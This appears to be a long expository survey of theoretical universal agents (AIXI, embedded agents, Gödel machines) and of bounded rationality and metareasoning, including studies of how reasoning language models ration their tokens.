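Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute this to discounting. Because early rewards count most, the agent has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, when it still relies heavily on its prior.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) adds periods of exploration to AIXI's method. For any choice of universal machine, it is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that its average shortfall from the best available value converges to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. A stronger condition requires the shortfall itself to converge to zero, not just its average. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can meet this condition across all computable environments, but in 2019 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter presented an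 agent that explores at random and meets it.

In another method, *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as though that environment were true, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture. In some of those environments, pulling the right lever would be the best action, so the agent would soon pull it and discover that hell does not exist.

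If hell did exist, however, the same procedure would send the agent there. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, warn that random exploration can leave an agent permanently incapacitated. The guarantees still hold in this case, because they compare the agent with the best it could still do from where it is. In a hell where every action gives a reward of 0, the best available value is 0 and the agent achieves it. BayesExp will take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. For this reason, Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, and they leave open what standard would be better. An agent that always avoids what it believes is dangerous may never find out that it was wrong, but an agent that tests every such belief will not survive if one is correct. Choosing between these policies requires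 some idea of how dangerous the world is, and the universal prior was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Worlds that contain the agent

AIXI's definition also puts the agent outside its world, so nothing that happens in the environment can alter its policy. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that the game isn't running the player. A real machine is an *embedded agent*, computed by hardware that is part of the world, and an accident that damages the hardware may change how the machine chooses.

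AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI's own policy cannot be approximated in this way, so neither AIXI nor a world with another AIXI in it belongs to the class that the mixture covers. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each faces an environment to which its prior gives no weight, and the theorem that its predictions converge to the truth no longer applies.

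Economists call the missing condition a *grain of truth*, meaning that an agent gives some positive probability to what is actually the case. Adding the missing policy to the possibilities an agent considers isn't enough to meet this condition. Suppose agent 1 adds agent 2's policy. This changes agent 1's beliefs, so its best policy may change. Agent 2 must then consider that new policy, which may change agent 2's best policy. If it does, the policy agent 1 added is out of date.

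*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this circularity. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, such as "is this program's probability of printing 1 greater than 1/2?" A program could ask this about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. The program then prints 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

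If AIXI considers every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate, these include worlds with other agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this result from binary outputs to larger alphabets. Wyeth and Hutter regard this reflective version of AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated answer to embeddedness, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

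### An agent that predicts its own actions

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to let Solomonoff's mixture predict actions and percepts as one sequence. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examine the approach under the name *joint AIXI*, with mixed results.

Wyeth and Hutter consider perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which each percept just repeats the agent's action. A person would notice this within a few steps, and AIXI's ordinary mixture would learn it as quickly. But they show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns the pattern reliably. Its probability for the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed margin infinitely often. The joint mixture predicts actions as well as percepts, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it predicts the percepts badly.

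Part of the trouble arises because Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the mixture eventually learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

The negative result also covers only the case where an adversary picks the actions, and the sequence of actions that causes the failure is not computable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. It is still unknown whether the agent would behave well in ordinary environments.

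Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on joint prediction, but supply the missing grain of truth. Their agents assign credences to *universes*, each of which is a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues make these universes rich enough to contain the agents themselves by using either reflective oracles or a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*. The inductor answers queries about the predictions of a mixture whose programs can query the inductor itself, and they prove that a consistent set of answers exists. Both approaches have limitations. A reflective oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever without printing anything, and these outputs distort the mixture. The inductor leaves such programs out, but it allows only a limited number of queries per action, so its agents can plan only a finite number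 of steps ahead. All of them must also share one prior.

Agents of this kind treat their own actions as evidence about the rest of the universe. If two players run different programs of 1,000 bits each, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. If they run the same program, about 1,000 bits are enough, so a prior that favours short programs gives extra weight to universes with similar agents in them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent concludes that if it cooperates, its copy almost certainly will too, so it cooperates. AIXI treats its action as an input from outside the world, so it does not infer from the action what its copy will do at the same moment.

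Once the agents' beliefs again contain a grain of truth, their predictions about what actually happens converge to the truth. In games, agents with an unlimited or ever-growing planning horizon approach a state in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody tries, because embedding does not cure dogmatism. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that embedding may make dogmatism worse. An ordinary dogmatic agent expects a bad outcome if it deviates from its policy, whereas an embedded one can also take the deviation itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. They also prove that an agent with a fixed planning horizon can fail to converge to the best response to its own beliefs, even when those beliefs contain a grain of truth. This refutes a conjecture about Self-AIXI, a 2023 version of AIXI that predicts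 its own future choices and plans one step ahead.

These embedded agents are still incomputable, and agents that model one another must all consult the same oracle. The theory also doesn't explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own decision algorithm or goals.

### Approximations that run

Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, along with the original. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each one for at most *t* steps per action. Choosing each action takes time of the order of *t* × 2^*l*, so every extra bit of program length doubles that time. With programs of up to 100 bits, it would have to consider about 10³⁰ candidates each time it acts.

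In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published MC-AIXI, which runs on ordinary computers. It replaces the mixture over all programs with one over a much smaller family of models that predict from the last few percepts and actions, and it estimates each action's value by simulating random continuations. It learned, without being told the rules, to play small games such as noughts and crosses, simplified poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze.

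The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies universal induction to its own future reward instead of to the environment. It predicts its total reward over a fixed number of steps, rounded down to one of a finite set of levels, so that with ten levels a total of 0.37 counts as 0.3. The agent remains a theoretical construction. According to *From AGI to ASI*, algorithms that approximate AIXI are still impractical, and the computation that brute-force versions need for each equal gain in Legg-Hutter intelligence would grow very rapidly.

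## Deciding how much to think

AIXI works through every possible future before it acts, as though calculating took no time. A real machine has to stop calculating at some point, and I. J. Good's type II rationality covers the decision about when to stop, because it takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. One of Good's examples was chess, where a computation consists of looking one move beyond some position and revising the estimates of the moves that lead there. With a fixed time for each move, a type II rational player would carry out the series of computations that led to the best choice within that time.

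### What a computation is worth

To apply Good's standard, an agent has to compare thinking with acting. The usual measure is the *value of computation*:

value of a computation = expected value of the option chosen after it − expected value of the option that looks best now − cost of the computation.

The agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) relates this measure to the value of information in Bayesian decision theory. A doctor can judge the value of a medical test by how much it should improve the choice of treatment, and an agent can judge the value of a calculation in the same way.

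Suppose option A is worth 5 for certain, while B is worth either 7 or 1 with equal chance, which averages 4. Without further thought, the agent takes A. If it calculates B's value first, half the time it finds a 7 and switches to B, and half the time it finds a 1 and stays with A. Its choice is then worth 6 on average, so the calculation gains 1 and is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than 1. If A were worth 7.5, the calculation would gain nothing, because no result could change the choice.

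An agent that evaluates computations one at a time can stop thinking too soon. Suppose option A is worth 5.5, and option B is worth 4 plus two unknown amounts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. After learning one amount, the agent expects B to be worth 5 or 3, so it still chooses A and gains nothing. If it learns both, it has a one in four chance of finding that B is worth 6, which is a gain of 0.5, so the average gain is 0.125. If each calculation subtracts 0.05 from the agent's gain, an agent that looks only one step ahead will not calculate at all. It would do better to learn one amount and continue only if that amount is +1. This plan subtracts 0.075 on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.05.

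In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used the term "single-step assumption" for the shortcut of evaluating each computation as if it were the last. They showed that the assumption is untenable in general, but built a successful program on it.

The obvious remedy is to plan whole series of computations, but the number of plans grows very fast. Suppose an agent can choose among ten computations, each with two possible results, and has time for three. It can choose the second based on the first result, and the third based on both earlier results. That gives 10 × 9² × 8⁴ plans, or about 3.3 million, even if the decision involves only two options.

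### The regress

An agent can compare plans for how to think before it acts, but comparing them also takes time, so choosing a plan is a second decision problem, often harder than the first. If the agent takes a shortcut, it may miss the best plan, and if it deliberates about which shortcut to take, it faces a third problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by optimising the agent's whole program rather than its individual decisions.

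Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The options in the basic problem, D₀, are amounts of money. D₁ adds methods of deciding on an amount, D₂ adds methods of choosing a method, and so on without end. It is unclear which of these problems the saver faces, and whether the whole series has a rational solution.

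The economist Barton Lipman formalized the regress in 1991. In Thorstad's account of this approach, one extends the series past all the finite levels and proves that it eventually converges, typically after uncountably many steps (more than can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The limit is a single problem that contains every option for acting or deliberating at any level, so the regress stops there. A rational agent takes the best option in the limit problem, which also determines what is rational at the levels below. For example, if the best option is to book the first hotel room that meets a certain standard, booking that room is rational and thinking further about how to choose is irrational.

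In 2000, Philippe Mongin instead looked for a level above which rational deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad reports that Mongin found such a level only for procedures that return the same action whatever the state of the world, which are usually irrational because they ignore the evidence.

Lipman's result shows that the regress can have an end, but a limited agent can't work through uncountably many levels to reach it. Thorstad makes a similar objection. He argues that each level takes more work to solve than the one below, and that higher levels soon add little benefit, so the limit problem has little to do with the decisions that limited agents face.

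### Rational deliberation and irrational acts

Thorstad's other paradox is that sensible deliberation sometimes leads to acts that look irrational. A traveller decides to save effort by booking the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of her conference, and has three stars and breakfast. She passes up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method was reasonable, but she would probably change the booking if someone pointed out the better room. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that the rational thing to do is to be irrational when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth.

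Simon's definition of procedural rationality avoids the paradox by counting behaviour as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad thinks this definition is too permissive. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Experiments suggest that they sense they might be wrong. But checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so accepting this one without checking may follow from a sensible policy. Simon's definition would then count the belief that the ball costs 10 cents as rational, a conclusion Thorstad rejects.

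Thorstad's own solution, *level separation*, applies a separate standard at each level. A booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility, and a method of choosing is rational if no other method does, with the effort included. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally but booked irrationally. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because the first is about the method and the second is about the booking. Level separation also weakens the regress, since each level has its own solution and nobody has to solve all the levels together. Thorstad suggests that people may face only the first few levels. At the twelfth, it may be rational not to deliberate at all.

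This removes the contradiction but gives little practical help. Thorstad offers a standard for judging methods but no procedure for finding good ones, so a chess player with one minute left still doesn't know whether to spend it thinking.

The standard for acts also remains as demanding as perfect rationality. The price of the ball follows logically from the question, just as a distant digit of π follows from π's definition. Someone who sensibly decides not to calculate the digit and then bets on the wrong one has acted irrationally by the standard of an agent certain of every logical truth. If Thorstad instead judged the bet by the credences of a limited reasoner, the bet might count as rational, but then so might a bet that the ball costs 10 cents.

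Part of Thorstad's argument also depends on blame. In his example, a mother preoccupied with work and unpaid bills borrows too much, and her family loses its home. He holds that she deliberated rationally but that her family can blame her for taking the loan, so taking it must have been irrational. Readers who think she deserves no blame can reject this part of the argument.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

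Designers of AI systems have mostly used approximations to type II rationality. In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied *anytime algorithms*, which have an answer ready whenever someone interrupts them and give better answers the longer they run. Many game programs work this way. They search one move ahead, then two, then three, and if time runs out they play the best move from the last completed search. A *contract algorithm* must be given its time limit before it starts.

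With an anytime algorithm, the agent only has to decide when to stop. Suppose tests show that a route planner's answers are worth 60 on average after one second, 80 after two, 90 after three and 95 after four, and that each second of delay reduces an answer's value by 8. The third second adds 10, more than the 8 lost to delay, but the fourth adds only 5, so the planner should stop after three. Looking one step ahead is enough here because each second adds less than the one before. Looking one step ahead fails in the example with two unknown amounts because the first calculation adds nothing and the whole gain comes from the second.

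The computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein, as quoted by Hüllermeier and colleagues, defines metareasoning as optimal if it controls a given method of deliberation as well as possible. This is easier to achieve than full type II rationality because the method itself doesn't have to be optimal. A planner with a poor search method can meet the definition by stopping its search at the right moment.

### Choosing what to search in a game

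Russell and Wefald applied the value of computation to Othello, a board game. Their program, MGSS*, treats each step of its search as a decision. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that first appeared in 1990, gives the rule in two steps:

1. Keep performing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost, until none has a positive value.
2. Play the move that now has the highest expected value.

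Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of 10, and the program is deciding whether to examine a position that might follow a different move. The result matters only if it raises the other move's estimated value above 10. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it raises the estimate to 13, and otherwise the estimate stays below 10, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. If no result could raise the estimate above 10, the program skips the position.

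The standard method at the time, *alpha-beta search*, also skips positions that cannot affect its answer, but it examines all the others down to a fixed depth, however unlikely they are to matter. Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same formula to evaluate positions, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Russell's improved version, MGSS2, won eight games and lost eight against alpha-beta search to depth 2, examining 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search to depth 6, it won six games to two and examined 76,371 positions, about one for every 60 of its opponent's 4.6 million. These results were preliminary, and the depth-6 match had only eight games. The comparison also counts positions rather than time, so it leaves out the work MGSS2 does to decide which positions to examine.

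### Training language models to ration their reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token costs computing time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training such models. Their method, RaM, scores a piece of reasoning as

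log P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(correct answer, given the question alone) − γ × number of tokens,

where P is the model's own probability and γ sets the price of a token. Reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.8 earns about 2.1 before the token cost. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 earns only about 0.1, so long reasoning doesn't pay on questions that the model can already answer.

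De Sabbata and colleagues had each model write four pieces of reasoning per question, kept those with above-average scores, trained the model on them, and repeated this for five rounds. They took up to 4,096 questions from four sets, covering school science, common sense, mathematical word problems and logical deduction. They compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, whatever its length.

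| Model and method | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama 3B, RaM | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama 8B, RaM | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

RaM cut token use by 23 per cent on the smaller model and 32 per cent on the larger one. The margins of error for accuracy overlap, so the safest reading is that accuracy stayed about the same. A question counted as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. With RaM, the smaller model wrote 50 per cent less on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 per cent less under STaR. The larger model wrote 36 per cent less on easy questions with either method, so RaM shortened its output overall but did not match length to difficulty any better.

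Later methods save more tokens, partly because they start from models that write much more. *SmartThinker* (2026), for example, combines a reward for accuracy with an adjustable reward for length. When it was tested with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems, the average length fell from 9,980 tokens to 5,169, while accuracy rose from 60.7 to 61.9 per cent. Cutting off the original model's reasoning at about 8,000 tokens reduced its accuracy to 46.7 per cent, so choosing what to leave out matters more than imposing a limit.

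A model can also decide how long to reason before it starts. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to use its first token to choose whether to answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. Its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematical word problems, it used 76 per cent fewer tokens without further training. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes a method that trains only this first token, which determines whether the model writes out long reasoning.

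### Optimal metareasoning or a learned habit?

These models learn a habit of using tokens where doing so was worthwhile in training. RaM's score uses the correct answer, which is available in training but not when someone asks the model a new question. The term for the question alone is the same for all four pieces of reasoning, so it cancels out when RaM compares each score with the average score. RaM therefore keeps the better reasoning even if none of it helped enough to justify the computation, whereas an agent guided by the value of computation would not reason at all. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) observes that RaM optimises reasoning abilities the model already has, without adding a component to monitor them.

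To calculate the value of continuing, a model would have to compare, at each point in its reasoning, the chance that its current answer is right with the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that many methods estimate only the chance of a correct final answer. If that chance is 50 per cent, stopping helps when the current answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right and hurts when it has a 25 per cent chance.

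Zhou and colleagues compared stopping with continuing at 379 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Continuing reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of these points, the model kept the correct answer in all four continuations, so overthinking mostly wasted tokens. The researchers then tested a rule that knew the correct answers and stopped the reasoning at the best point each time. It saved 39 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. No rule without access to the answers improved accuracy while saving tokens. The 39 per cent therefore doesn't measure how irrational the models are, because a model that doesn't know the answer may have no way to tell when to stop.

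Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of habit in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with points for each problem and one token budget for the whole exam. A type II rational agent would favour problems that offer many points for few tokens. The models mostly worked through the problems in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones. In the 20-problem exams, the number of tokens used on a problem had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its points (0 would mean no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

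In the exams with 10 problems, the models picked the best-value problems no more often than chance would. About a third of the tokens went to problems that the same model had failed to solve with a much larger budget. Telling the models to plan made most of them try more problems, but it didn't lead them to favour the valuable ones. When Fan and colleagues put hard problems worth few points first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when easy problems worth many points came first.

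An agent that calculated the value of its computations would respond to the points, because they affect what each computation is worth. The other five models were smaller and open-weight, so anyone can download them. The tests did not include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may ration their tokens better.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) provides some evidence about stronger models. It describes an agent that explicitly chooses what to compute next. The agent did better than ordinary agents in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also used more of its budget, which may explain part of the gain. But the ordinary agents had the same budget, so they were not making the best use of it.

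## The best program for a given machine

A designer can avoid the regress of deciding how much to think by choosing a whole program, which settles in advance how the agent will think in every situation. In 1973 Levin found a single method that is at most a constant factor slower than any possible program.

### Running every program at once

Levin search applies to problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as factoring a large number. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) notes that trying every possible answer always works eventually, but the time required grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

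Levin's procedure tries programs instead of answers. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. It checks each program's output and stops at the first correct answer. Solomonoff's M weights programs in the same way, but uses the weights to divide up belief rather than time. Levin recalls being excited by Kolmogorov's use of the universal Turing machine to define complexity, and noticing that a similar construction worked for search.

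Suppose a program of ℓ bits would solve the problem in *t* seconds, including the time to check its answer. Levin search gives this program a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total time, so the search finishes within 2^ℓ × *t* seconds. For a program that takes one second, this limit is about 12 days if the program is 20 bits long. If it is 100 bits long, the limit is about 10³⁰ seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, and most useful programs are far longer.

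The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If the best factoring program is 100 bits long, Levin search takes at most about 10³⁰ times as long as that program, whether the number to factor has ten digits or ten thousand. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and by that convention Levin search is optimal.

The computer scientist Luca Trevisan, in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (2010), asked whether the factor could grow as a fixed power of the program's length instead of exponentially. There is strong reason to doubt this, because for any problem with an answer, one program just prints that answer. This program is only slightly longer than the answer and finishes almost at once. A search procedure with the smaller factor would take at most that factor times as long as this program,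 so it would find every answer quickly, including the answers to NP-hard puzzles. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve all such puzzles quickly.

### Searching for proofs

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) removed the multiplying factor for a different class of problems. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" here means that one can formally prove the solutions correct and prove time limits that are quick to compute.

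An example is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose time grows as *n* to the power of 2.81, and there may be faster methods that nobody has found. Levin search is of little use here because, as far as Hutter knew, checking a product takes about as long as computing it.

Hutter's algorithm starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, and runs three processes in parallel:

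1. The first uses 10 per cent of the time to list all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some other program computes the same results within a stated time limit.
2. The second uses 10 per cent to calculate these limits for the current input, and records the program with the lowest one.
3. The third uses 80 per cent to run the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until an attempt finishes.

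If any program provably solves the problem within *t* steps, the algorithm takes at most

5*t* + *d* × (the time needed to calculate *t*) + *c*.

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. Its successful attempt may take twice as long as necessary, and the earlier attempts together take about as long again, for a total of 4*t*. Dividing by 80 per cent gives 5*t*.

The exponentially large part of the running time is now in *c* and *d*, which don't depend on the input. The constant *c* covers the search for the proof and doubles with each additional bit of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is very short, it exceeds 10³⁰² steps. An algorithm that kept its list of proofs would do this search only once, and for large enough inputs 5*t* would exceed *c*. Hutter admits that his estimates of the constants are "tremendous", and wonders whether the search for asymptotically fast programs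 typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size.

The restriction to provable programs is essential because, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967, some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. Hutter avoids this difficulty by comparing his algorithm only with programs that have a proof of correctness. A correct program without such a proof may be faster than his algorithm by any margin.

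### A program that rewrites itself

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm can't improve their own search procedures. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber estimates that the resulting slowdowns typically exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He proposes the *Gödel machine*, which can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites.

The machine starts with a proof searcher and a problem solver, which can be any existing method. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for the resources used in computing. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite to the code now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged. When it finds one, the machine makes that rewrite.

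Such a proof doesn't always require calculating the utilities. It may be easy to show, for example, that doubling the speed of one part of the searcher is worth a moment's interruption. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial solver is AIXI*tl*, the time-limited version of AIXI, which needs an enormous set-up phase before it does anything useful. If the axioms state that pressing a lever always brings a reward, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and press the lever.

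Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". If the machine left its code alone, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. The value of leaving the code alone includes that possibility, so a proof that rewriting now is better also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. The guarantee assumes that the axioms are consistent and is relative to those axioms and the current searcher.

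It also applies only to rewrites that the machine makes. If the searcher finds no proof, the machine keeps its original code, however bad it is. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt a change because it works better in tests, without proving anything. Schmidhuber's earlier learning systems also worked without such proofs, keeping a self-modification if measured rewards rose afterwards and undoing it otherwise.

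### Agent functions and programs

Someone with a particular computer and a deadline can't ignore a factor of 10³⁰. Russell and Subramanian therefore treated the machine as fixed and counted every second of running time.

In their framework, the action that an agent function *f* gives for a moment may be to do nothing, for instance while the agent is still thinking. In each time step, the machine *M* executes a limited number of instructions from a program *l*, updates the program's memory and produces an action. The resulting behaviour, including any delays, is the agent function Agent(*l*, *M*).

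The agent functions that some program produces on time form the feasible set:

Feasible(*M*) = all *f* such that *f* = Agent(*l*, *M*) for some program *l* that *M* can run.

Let V(*f*, **E**) be the average utility that *f* achieves in a set of environments **E**, with each environment weighted by its probability. The two standards of rationality are then:

- Perfect rationality: *f* is optimal if it has the highest V(*f*, **E**) of all agent functions.
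- Bounded optimality: *l* is optimal if it has the highest V(Agent(*l*, *M*), **E**) of all programs that *M* can run.

Both standards use the same utilities and environments, and differ only in the set of options. Under perfect rationality, the best agent function is often one that no program on the given machine can implement.

### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of decision rules, each of which takes a known time and recommends an action of known average quality. A program is a sequence of these rules. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has.

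Their example has three rules. The quick rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the middle rule has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the slow rule has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The program isn't given the time in advance, but it receives a signal when the deadline comes.

If the program runs all three rules in order, the quick one finishes after 2 seconds and the middle one after 7. The slow one would finish after 14, which is too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3. The program's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow rule alone finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

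| Program | Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds | Deadline known to be 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rule alone | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Middle rule alone | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Slow rule alone | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the deadline is uncertain, the rule with the best recommendations is not the best program. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the best program is the slow rule alone, because running anything before it would make it late. If each second has a cost, as when a taxi is waiting outside, the best program is also a single rule, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time.

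With the uncertain deadline, the sequence only ties with the middle rule, because each rule's quality happens to be exactly a tenth of its running time. If the quick rule took 1 second instead of 2, the sequence would score 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, and no single rule would score more than 0.25. The quick first answer would then add more to the score than the delay to the better answer takes away.

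A perfectly rational agent would score at least 0.7 under either deadline, because it would follow the slow rule's recommendation immediately, which no program on this machine can do.

### The mail sorter

These rules model a machine that sorts letters. It scans the handwritten postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A neural network reads the postcode, and larger networks read more accurately but take longer. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, so the deadline is uncertain. The machine can also reject a letter without reading it, which takes no time and is at least as good as sending it to the wrong bin.

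Bernhard Boser and colleagues built a real machine of this kind, which used a single network. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that could run several networks one after another, chosen from a set of 40 with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. In the simulation, a network that took 1 second read 59 per cent of postcodes correctly, and one that took 3 seconds read 93 per cent.

With 40 networks, there are far too many possible sequences to test each one. Russell and Subramanian proved that some best sequence always runs the networks in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. A table reduces the work much further. For each network and finishing time, it records the highest value of any sequence that ends with that network at that time. Each entry can be calculated using only earlier entries, and filling in the table for these networks takes on the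 order of a million steps.

The best sequence of networks and the best single network both scored highest when about six letters arrived per minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the single network, with no extra computing power. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence gained by rejecting fewer letters, since a quick network nearly always had an answer ready. The sequence's score also hardly fell as arrival times became more irregular, whereas a single network can't adjust to the time available. Russell and Subramanian concluded that a limited agent in an unpredictable environment should have a range of default responses, from crude to sophisticated.

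### Optimal on a slightly faster machine

The exact optimum can change with any detail of the hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which ignores constant factors as the ordinary theory of algorithms does. Let V*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* achieves on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be the same machine running *k* times as fast. The program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that

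V*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀.

In other words, once environments are complex enough, *l* needs only a machine *k* times as fast to match the worst-case performance of any program on the original machine. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because a program that has to meet a deadline can't run for longer.

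The looser standard makes it possible to write one program for many kinds of deadline. This *universal program* runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the quick rule for the 2-second deadline and again for the 4-second one, and then runs the slow rule for the 8-second one.

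On a machine four times as fast, the universal program does at least as well as any rival on the original machine, whatever the deadline. Suppose a rival takes *t* seconds to reach its answer. The first deadline in the series that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the shorter deadlines add up to less than another 2*t*. The universal program therefore reaches an answer at least as good within 4*t* seconds of computing, which the faster machine completes in *t* seconds. If the programs in the series are only asymptotically optimal, the constant is 4 times the largest of their constants.

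In the example, the universal program produces the quick rule's answer after half a second on the faster machine, and the slow rule's after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the sequence of all three rules produces the quick rule's answer after 2 seconds and the middle rule's after 7. Russell and Subramanian also tried the universal program on the simulated mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, it sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the program designed for each arrival pattern did on the original machine.

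The universal program can stop when a signal marks the deadline. If there is no deadline but each second of delay makes the result less valuable, the designer has to specify how good an answer must be before the program stops.

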